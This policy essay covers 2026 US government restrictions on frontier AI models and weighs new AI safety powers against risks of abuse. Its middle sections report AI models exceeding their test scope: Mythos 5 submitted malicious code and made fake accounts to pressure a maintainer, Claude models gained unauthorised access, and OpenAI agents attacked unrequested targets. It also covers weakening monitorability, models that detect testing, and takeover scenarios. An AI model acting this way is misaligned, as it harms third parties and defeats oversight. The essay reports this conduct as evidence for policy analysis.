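The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), argues that this was routine defensive work. The company found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but a government with access to the Amazon report could have repeated the tests.

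On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On 30 June, he told Anthropic in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic also agreed to look for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government.

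OpenAI had by then received its own request from two White House offices, which asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", in a blog post quoted in the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

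### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had read it or when companies would start using it. A few days later, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) described a reported exemption for cheaper open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

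In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big companies had read it, while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal bodies for the documents, describing them in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) as the rules the government now uses to govern AI. Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

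The secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether review is still voluntary. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Without a published standard, a company that waits three months for approval cannot show that officials have treated it unfairly. The classified tests may need to stay secret because they could help attackers, but published deadlines and a right of appeal would not help them.

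### Security measure, licensing system or personal discretion?

The government argues that the models were dangerous and that it acted quickly. A Commerce Department spokesman said in Fortune (2026) that officials had worked to keep America's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security". The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) doubts the legal grounds but accepts that public evidence supported the fear of foreign military intelligence services using such models. The framework was not due until August, seven weeks away, and a government that believed a dangerous model was already in public use could hardly have waited for it. But this argument depends on how much Fable 5 added to what attackers could already do, and the government has not published evidence of this.

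Ball thought the security problem was real. But in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day of OpenAI's limited release, he wrote that events had confirmed his view of the June order as an involuntary approval regime. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

Adam Conner makes a similar charge in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one, because every developer saw what had happened to Anthropic. In one hypothetical, the administration secretly accepts the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and refuses the Democrats. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos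 may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Just Security's essay, published before the export controls, interprets the June order as rule by executive discretion. It describes a "Chokepoint State", in which officials control access to something valuable and use that control to reward allies and punish enemies. Large companies may welcome this if it makes them trusted partners and keeps smaller rivals out. The private preview of the framework fits this description well. But the theory is hard to test because it can explain both favours to a company and punishments.

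These readings are compatible, since officials could have had a good reason to restrict Fable 5 and still have taught the industry that it needs their permission. OpenAI's release is the best evidence for de facto licensing, because the company accepted a limit it disliked and waited for clearance. The evidence would be stronger if a company had refused a similar request and suffered for it. Anthropic's case is different because for 18 days the company needed an actual licence to serve foreign users.

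### Did the order cause what followed?

Ten days after Trump signed an order on voluntary model review, the government imposed a licence requirement. The dates alone support Sacks, but a slippery slope is only one of three explanations that fit them.

The order may have made intervention easier. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but said it built "significant institutional architecture", and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) likewise described scaffolding for a mandatory system. Both describe a cost-lowering slope well, but most of the scaffolding did not exist on 12 June, and the departments still had seven weeks to design the tests and procedures. The letter to Anthropic cited none of these, and it came from the Commerce Department, which had only a consulting role under the order.

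The order probably mattered more in OpenAI's case. A limited release to partners known to the government resembles what section 3 of the order describes, and OpenAI said it was working with the administration on the order's framework and on a "repeatable process" for later models. But the White House had made much the same request about Mythos a month before Trump signed the order. Ball's own remark about an improvised licensing regime dates from then, which is evidence that the regime didn't begin with the June order. The order might still have helped by showing officials that Trump, who had balked in May, would now accept intervention.

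Another explanation is that existing law made the order unnecessary. The letter relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets the Commerce Department send an individual company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk of foreign military-intelligence use. The department had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but never one nearly this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

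Mayer Brown found several weaknesses in the legal argument. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also contradicted the department's earlier position that its export rules did not cover cloud computing, which a bill in Congress would have brought under them. And the military-intelligence rule names particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign person. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. Anthropic obeyed at once, so the department didn't need a new law to secure compliance, but existing law might not have supported the letter in court.

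The remaining explanation, that alarm about the models' cyber abilities led to both the order and the restrictions, fits the evidence best. The alarm began in April, before the order, and it explains why officials approached Anthropic in May, wrote an order mainly about cybersecurity in June, and then turned to OpenAI. Export-control law let the government act so quickly. If this explanation is right, the order made the 12 June letter only slightly more likely, though it may have had a somewhat larger effect on the likelihood of the request to OpenAI.

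That judgement could change if the government released its records. The table lists evidence that would help to separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The order lowered the cost of intervention | Officials used its tests, staff or procedures to choose the June restrictions, or restrictions became faster and more frequent once the framework was ready |
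| Existing law made the order unnecessary | The Commerce Department was drafting an export-control letter before 2 June, or a court upheld the department's reading of the law |
| Alarm about cyber abilities drove both | The same threat assessments appear in the files for the order and the restrictions, and officials treated equally capable models alike whoever made them |

More than one of these could be true. The order could also make compulsory review easier to impose later, even if it did not do so in June. By August the government had a finished framework, and Anthropic had promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and to lend them technical staff and computing power. A future administration that wanted compulsory review would start with far more in place than the Trump administration had in May.

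### Escalation or retaliation?

If officials were worried about cyberattacks, the June restrictions were an escalation, because the government went from asking to ordering for the same purpose. If officials instead used a security power to punish Anthropic, as a federal judge found the Pentagon had done earlier in the year, they were repurposing that power.

There is some evidence of retaliation. The government recalled Anthropic's Fable 5 because of a technique that, according to Anthropic, revealed only capabilities that competitors' models also had, yet it left those models alone. At first it gave Anthropic only verbal evidence. On 5 June, a week before the letter, Trump had directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, which some experts took as a response to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have avoided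 the crisis with a different political communications strategy. If so, access to Fable 5 depended partly on how Anthropic talked to officials, which is a poor test of a model's safety.

Other evidence points towards a security motive. Amazon's report came from outside the government. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, yet officials restricted its next model within two weeks. *Fables*, by the blogger longerramblings, took this as a sign that officials were following a principle broader than hostility to Anthropic's Claude models. The government restored access first to organisations that defend critical infrastructure, and it lifted the controls after Anthropic made a technical fix. The known terms do not mention the Pentagon contract or the model's political answers, although Lutnick's statement that Fable now had "alignment" with American interests, reported by Fortune (2026),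 was vague enough to cover almost anything.

The comparison with OpenAI supports the view that officials had a real security concern, but it does not rule out bias. The government made a request to OpenAI before its launch, while its order to Anthropic took away a product people were already using. Hostility toward Anthropic could have made the government act more harshly, even if it was not why the government acted. Ball, who knew the administration from the inside, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme caution about national security.

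On balance, escalation is more likely than repurposing. But if Commerce Department officials knew on 12 June that GPT-5.5 could do everything described in the Amazon report and still restricted only Anthropic's models, retaliation would be a much better explanation than escalation.

### A problem for both sides

Opponents of AI safety powers had largely got what they wanted by early June. Congress had not given the government any power to block models, and Sacks had helped weaken the executive order. The government acted anyway, under a law that may not have covered AI models, without a hearing or a published standard. Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning about improvisation proved at least as accurate as Sacks's warning about licensing. These events were an imperfect test because Trump had already signed the order, but the process they wanted was not yet ready to use.

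Supporters of new powers have to explain why anyone should trust a written limit when the disclaimer in section 3(c) did not stop the June letter. Conner calls the administration's conduct a stark contradiction of the order. It probably did not legally contradict the order, because the disclaimer covered only one section and the letter relied on other laws, but that distinction does little to help a company whose product has become unavailable overnight.

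Anthropic still wanted a law. On the day of the order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would not prevent a repeat of what happened in June unless it also covered the older powers. Conner proposes disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, whichever authority officials use. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause might not have blocked the June letter, which cited the risk of foreign military-intelligence use rather than catastrophic risk.

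## What harm can come from withholding safety powers?

Without new safety powers, a government may have no lawful way to stop a dangerous AI model in time. It may also use an older law that may not fit, as the Trump administration did in June 2026. The case for granting a power depends on how likely a disaster is and whether that power would stop it.

### Which power could interrupt which disaster?

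A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. Government testers could discover the ability before release, and the government could then limit distribution to give defenders time to repair their systems, as Anthropic tried to do voluntarily with Mythos. A shutdown order would cut off criminals who were already using a closed model, but it would not affect copies of an open-weight model on their own computers.

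Timing matters even more with biological weapons, because a virus keeps spreading after officials switch off the model that helped design it, so testing and blocking would have to come before release. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for a blocking power, notes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. He was less sure how soon the danger would come, writing that cyber risks had arrived and that biological ones "may soon follow". Governments can also reduce this danger without any power over AI models. Anthropic's companion proposal, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recommends screening orders for synthetic genes and stockpiling protective equipment.

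A model can escape control before its release, while the developer is using it for internal research. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging during development. A power that covered only releases would miss these risks. The FRONTIER Act would also cover development and internal use.

### Misbehaviour in tests and weaker oversight

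In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

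The model's written reasoning often treated its targets as part of the simulation. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario and found that the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

Companies can miss AI safety incidents in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a fourth case, which Anthropic found in August after assembling more transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missed case is a reason for compulsory outside scrutiny, though none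 of these incidents came close to a catastrophe.

Oversight is also getting harder. Developers often use a second AI model to monitor an AI agent. The monitor reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, and can block an action before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For example, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so monitors have less to read.

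### How fast AI is improving

METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete half the time, judged by how long skilled people need for the same task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year, that would multiply it by:

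2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

If Congress took two years to pass a bill and the trend continued, the time horizon would be about 100 times longer by the time the bill became law.

The trend may not carry over to other kinds of work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 and 41 times too long. These results are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run its own research. They are less reassuring about cyberattacks, because the evidence of fast progress is strongest in software.

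### Christiano's warning and a more sceptical view

In a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of its nonprofit foundation. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions that humans make today, and nobody could stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A few days later, speaking as a private citizen, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

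These numbers are one expert's judgement. Nobody can check them against past takeovers, so they could be much too high or too low. Christiano cited METR's findings and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Both are good evidence of rapid progress, but a takeover would also require AI systems to seek power and people to fail to stop them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to transform society, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit how quickly this happens. Two of them compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. All three want a broad range of defences, with much more attention to society's resilience.

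If institutions adopt AI slowly, governments have more time to design careful powers and to learn from small failures. But slow adoption is a better reason to doubt a sudden takeover than to doubt a cyberattack. A hospital may need years to change how it uses AI, but criminals don't need its cooperation to attack it, and its slowness in updating old software would help them.

### Amodei's position from June to November

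In June, Dario Amodei compared AI models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. He wanted mandatory testing by outside experts and a government power to block or reverse a release, limited to four listed risks and protected against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He also suggested that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI as capable as the government's. Anthropic's companion proposal would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Even so, Axios said the ideas went far beyond anything being seriously considered in Washington.

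By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling advanced AI. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

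Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier development. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". In passages quoted by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei said the government should be able to block a model's training and internal use as well as its release, through a "well-defined administrative process". Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

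The power Amodei sought had therefore expanded in five months from releases to what companies do internally. The summer's incidents explain this change better than a slippery slope does, and the FRONTIER Act's growing list of dangers was not a slippery slope either. But the November plan would let an agency extend the waiting period "substantially". Unless the law set a maximum, a hostile administration could use that discretion to hold back a critic's research.

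Amodei has a commercial interest in this debate because Anthropic sells AI models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) pointed out that the company's shares had begun trading less than two weeks before the November essay. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argued that Anthropic was already winning the AI race and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown could help a leading company keep its lead.

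The proposed rules would also restrict Anthropic, which said it had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so the delay was probably useful mainly because it gave Anthropic time to protect the model's weights from theft. Where Amodei's evidence and AISI's findings overlap, AISI's findings deserve more trust because AISI has no models to sell, though Amodei's commercial interest doesn't make his evidence wrong.

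### Laws written in haste

A government that waits for a disaster may then legislate too quickly. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The House approved the final bill on 24 October, one day after its introduction. The Senate passed it 98–1 on 25 October, and President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October. Members had little time to study the bill, which contained more than 100 pages of changes to other laws.

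Parts of the Patriot Act applied to much more than terrorism. One section let police investigating any crime search a property with a warrant and tell the owner only later. By 2013, only about one in 200 requests for such searches concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs. The NSA also came to use a section of the Act as the legal basis for its bulk collection of phone records. Congress had set 16 sections to expire at the end of 2005, but it made 14 of them permanent.

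This is better historical evidence of panicked lawmaking than *Radical Optionality* offered, but it doesn't show that an earlier, narrower law would have prevented the panic. Congress had regulated national-security wiretaps since 1978, and it loosened those rules after the attacks. A modest AI law might likewise give a frightened Congress a sensible procedure to use, or just something to amend.

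### Companies without outside checks

If governments have no power over frontier models, the companies that build them decide how much risk everyone else bears. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. That may be true, but the redactions leave the public unable to check a conclusion that affects everyone.

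*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, considers a more extreme danger, the use of AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this check. A company insider could also secretly train models to be loyal to one person, and those models could pass the loyalty on to the successors they help build. The proposed precautions include auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems.

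The same research warns that a head of state could use AI in this way, so giving one official control over every frontier model might make a coup easier. The research is therefore a stronger argument for powers to inspect models and divide control over them than for a single off-switch. Amodei's June essay also argued that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI, citing the East India Company as a business that took on some qualities of a state.

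### Harm that no later law can undo

A court can strike down a bad licensing rule and a legislature can repeal it, but neither can recall model weights that people have already copied or bring back the victims of an engineered epidemic. After a takeover, there might be no legislature able to pass the missing law. "It would be hard for humanity to recover," Christiano said in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026).

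Even a government that acted before an AI takeover was complete might struggle to stop it. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano warned an AI system could recruit human allies and create confusion about whether AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. This is a reason to decide in advance who may order a shutdown and how they must announce it, so that people can more easily recognise a genuine order.

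Abuse of power can be irreversible too. A government that used AI to entrench itself could disable the courts and elections that normally correct mistakes. An objector who fears this outcome has as much reason to worry about irreversible harm as someone who fears a rogue AI system.

### Why a safety power may do little good

American law does not bind developers in China, and the best Chinese models are only months behind. Lifland estimated that a 60-to-90-day waiting period starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an international agreement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) argues that American limits would also slow China, because its companies would have weaker American models to copy or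 steal. Even so, a delay of a few months is more useful for fixing software than for learning how to control a superhuman AI system.

Regulators may also lack the competence they need. AISI is an experienced tester, but its set-up gave Mythos 5 the internet access that the model misused. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Companies struggle with safety rules as well. Amodei wrote in June that, in Anthropic's experience, a fixed list of safety requirements could put 95% of the compliance effort into things that hardly matter while missing some of the biggest risks. A company can correct such a list in its own policy much faster than Congress can amend a law.

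A dangerous model might pass its tests. Christiano told his Toronto audience that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. Government approval could then make the public less careful.

Even if a possible harm is large, a given safety power may not reduce it. If the risk of an AI takeover is as high as Christiano thinks, a duty to report accidents within 72 hours might barely change that risk if nobody had the authority to act on the reports. A power to halt internal training could reduce the risk much more, but only if officials could recognise a dangerous model early enough and foreign developers did not soon build the same thing.

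## What evidence should decide whether to withhold a power?

A legislator deciding on a safety power has to compare the disasters it might prevent with the abuses it might make more likely. A rough comparison needs three estimates: the power's net benefit leaving those abuses aside, how much it raises their probability, and the loss if they happen.

### The decision rule

Let V be A's net benefit taken alone and L the loss from B. Let p₁ be the chance of B if the government has A, and p₀ the chance if it doesn't. Then:

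value of granting A = V − (p₁ × L)

value of withholding A = −(p₀ × L)

Withholding is better when (p₁ − p₀) × L is greater than V. In words:

withhold A if (added probability of B) × (loss from B) > net benefit of A

To illustrate with invented numbers, say an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and A would cut its chance over ten years from 2% to 1.5%. A is then worth 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 units. The added probability at which a legislator should start to refuse A depends on how bad B is:

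if B costs 200 units: 5 / 200 = 2.5 percentage points

if B costs 1,000 units: 5 / 1,000 = 0.5 percentage points

In the second case, B is as bad as the catastrophe, so A is worth having only if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of B.

The 5 units of benefit leave out A's own drawbacks. If delays and paperwork take away 2 units, the net benefit is 3, and refusing A is justified if it raises the chance of a B that does 200 units of harm by 1.5 percentage points. A power can also cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that compulsory shutdown switches would do this. If there were a 0.1% chance that a hijacked switch would cause a catastrophe, A's net benefit would fall by another unit.

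Escalation and repurposing need separate estimates. Suppose granting a power adds 10 percentage points to the chance of stricter licensing, which would do 20 units of harm, and one point to the chance of political censorship, which would do 200. Each risk adds 2 units of expected harm, 4 in total, so a power with 5 units of benefit is still worth granting. An objector who multiplied the added chance of stricter licensing by the harm of censorship would get 20 units and wrongly reject the power.

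### When refusing A makes B likelier

If B is more likely without A, the added probability is negative and the objection becomes an argument for A. For example, a statute that replaced informal pressure with hearings and appeals might lower the chance of politically motivated blocking from 15% to 12%. That reduction would add 3% × 200 = 6 units to the 5 units of safety benefit. Someone who cared only about political abuse should support the statute even if it did nothing for safety.

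Londoño (2026), an opponent of licensing, comes close to this position in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*. He considers pre-approval by an agency like the Food and Drug Administration deeply flawed, but thinks the informal review of models in 2026 was somehow worse, calling it "a licensing system in disguise". A formal agency must give technical grounds tied to specific risks, publish its reasoning, and let companies and scientists criticise or appeal its decisions, but Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the export controls on its models lifted. Londoño therefore wants Congress to create a process limited to significant risks, with checks on the regulators.

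Alan Rozenshtein reached a similar conclusion in an essay for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his view that officials can do a great deal to control frontier models on national-security grounds but have no consistent rules for when to act or what standard to apply.

Londoño's view deserves extra weight because his employer, the Cato Institute, usually opposes new regulatory powers. But he compares formal licensing only with informal licensing, and a legislator must also consider the chance of having neither. If a court ruled that export-control law does not cover AI models, officials would lose one of their main informal tools, and a new statute might raise the chance of abuse. A statute that left the older powers in place could also raise it by giving officials one more tool.

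### Five kinds of evidence

The added probability is usually the hardest of the three estimates, and five kinds of evidence help to narrow it.

An objector should explain each step by which granting the power would lead to the harmful outcome. Comparable cases then show how often such steps happen, provided that they include every place that adopted a similar power and not only those where the harmful outcome followed. Existing powers also matter because they determine how likely that outcome is without the new power.

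The people who propose a power are rarely the ones likely to hold it. Xavier Becerra and later governors would inherit the emergency shutdown power that Governor Newsom recommended for California. The record of current officials is useful evidence about the next few years but a poor guide to 2040. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls the Trump administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. That is a reason to estimate a higher risk of misuse while those officials are in office.

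Reversibility affects the size of the loss from B more than the probability of B. A six-week delay to a critic's product might be a loss of 20 units, while a government using AI to make itself impossible to remove might be a loss of 1,000.

The table lists what to look for in three of the proposed powers.

| Evidence | Incident reporting | Power to block releases | Ban on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
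| Mechanism | Officials leak a critic's reports and hide a friend's | An official uses a weak safety claim to delay a critic's launch | Evasion leads to website blocking and checks on cloud customers |
| Comparable cases | Accident reporting in aviation and medicine | Drug approvals and export licences | Encryption export controls and bans on file-sharing sites |
| Existing powers | Subpoenas, state reporting laws, foreign regulators | Export controls and procurement laws | Export controls and criminal law |
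| Likely holders | Staff of a reporting office | A cabinet secretary, with or without a judge | Police, prosecutors and hosting companies |
| Can B be reversed? | The duty can end, but a leak cannot be undone | Usually, though a small company might not survive the delay | The law can, but the blocking system might remain |

### Incident reporting

Reporting alone doesn't prevent incidents, so its benefit depends on whether companies report the right ones and whether someone acts on the reports. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the EU's reporting duty has important limits and that serious incidents could go unreported. Its examples include the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. Reporting might therefore be worth only 1 unit on the invented scale.

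The smaller a power's benefit, the less added risk is needed to justify rejecting it. Suppose reporting has a benefit of 1 unit. If the feared outcome is a selective leak with a harm of 10 units, reporting should be refused only if it raises the chance of a leak by more than 10 percentage points, which seems unlikely. If the feared outcome is political licensing, with a harm of 200 units, any increase above half a point is enough. Volokh suggests that people worried about slippery slopes might, in some fields, oppose even a modest step unless its benefits are really great. People often assume instead that a weak power needs little justification because it does little harm.

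Half a point is a low threshold, but the link between reporting and political licensing is weak. Officials already know which companies build frontier models, and reporting under Biden's 2023 order did not lead to licensing. Refusing to require reporting would also keep less information from officials than it appears to, because Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, according to LawAI, lets European regulators share incident information with American ones. The best evidence against a reporting duty would be a record of other agencies leaking confidential safety reports to punish companies.

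### A power to block releases

Blocking could do much more good, so 5 units is a more reasonable guess for its benefit. The hypothetical figures used earlier for the FRONTIER Act were a 12% chance of politically motivated blocking with the bill and 9% without it. If that abuse would do 200 units of harm, the bill adds 3% × 200 = 6 units of expected harm, slightly more than its benefit. If the true gap were two percentage points, the added harm would be 4 units and the benefit would outweigh it. The decision therefore depends on how much officials can already do with export controls and procurement laws.

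An order to stop a release and an order to stop a running system deserve separate estimates, because a power that officials can't carry out brings little benefit but keeps all of its slippery-slope risk. Stopping a release is fairly simple if the developer obeys. Stopping a system that has escaped its operator's control may be very hard. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to such a system quickly. Officials might not know where it was running, and in two recent events backup generators kept data centres going when they lost their grid connection. If companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts to get a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone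 would do it.

Engineers have solved an easier version of this problem. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that emergency shutdown systems are standard at refineries and chemical plants. These systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. An official deciding whether to switch off an AI model would usually have to rely on judgement, and might cut off millions of users who had nothing to do with the danger.

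The wording of the trigger therefore affects both which abuses the rule prevents and which dangers it covers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. This definition would make it harder to justify shutting down a model for criticising the president if its developer had designed it to answer freely. It would also fail to cover a developer who deliberately built something dangerous. But "risky" is vague, and an official could argue that a politically embarrassing answer was both risky and unintended.

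### A ban on open weights

The benefit of an American ban depends mainly on what foreign developers do. The day after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised the model as available across borders. Lawfare reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model a day later, built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Japan's Sakana promoted a new model as free from the risk of export controls. The article treats these announcements as deliberate responses. The order came too late to have caused the development of these models, but it gave foreign developers a selling point and showed that they were ready to supply users whom America cut off.

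If a ban therefore lowered the chance of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth 1 unit. The harm to researchers and small companies that use open models might exceed that, which would be reason enough to reject the ban without any slippery-slope argument. But an agreement by China to adopt a similar ban might raise the net benefit to 8 units. If website blocking would do 200 units of harm, the risk of it would then justify refusing the ban only if the ban made blocking more than four percentage points more likely. Evidence about Chinese policy could therefore matter more to this decision than evidence about slippery slopes in the United States.

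Leicht predicts in *Locked Down* that governments will not tolerate highly capable models spreading freely, because users can train the safeguards out of them. If so, harsh controls may be likely whether or not Congress passes a ban now, so the ban would add less to their probability. But the prediction should also worry someone who objects to the ban, since it means that many officials would want harsh controls once they had the tools to impose them. An early ban with written limits could be better than a later one without them, but only if the limits lasted.

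Timing also matters because Congress can repeal a ban, but nobody can recall published model weights. A six-month delay on publication would keep both publication and a ban possible while testers looked for dangerous abilities. It would also need much less enforcement than a permanent ban.

### Who has to prove the case?

People who distrust such calculations often put the burden of proof on one side. Those guarding against catastrophe would grant A unless its opponents can show that it would do more harm than good, while those guarding against tyranny would refuse A unless its supporters can show that officials won't abuse it. James Madison expressed the second view when he wrote that "it is proper to take alarm at the first experiment on our liberties".

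The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, applies this view to AI. It warns that a regulatory choke point created with good intentions "will inevitably become a tool of political power" under later administrations, and it prefers voluntary testing through the Commerce Department. "Inevitably" is much too strong, because many government licensing offices have not become political weapons. The case for voluntary testing was also weakened in June 2026, when officials used export-control law against Anthropic even though model review was supposed to be voluntary.

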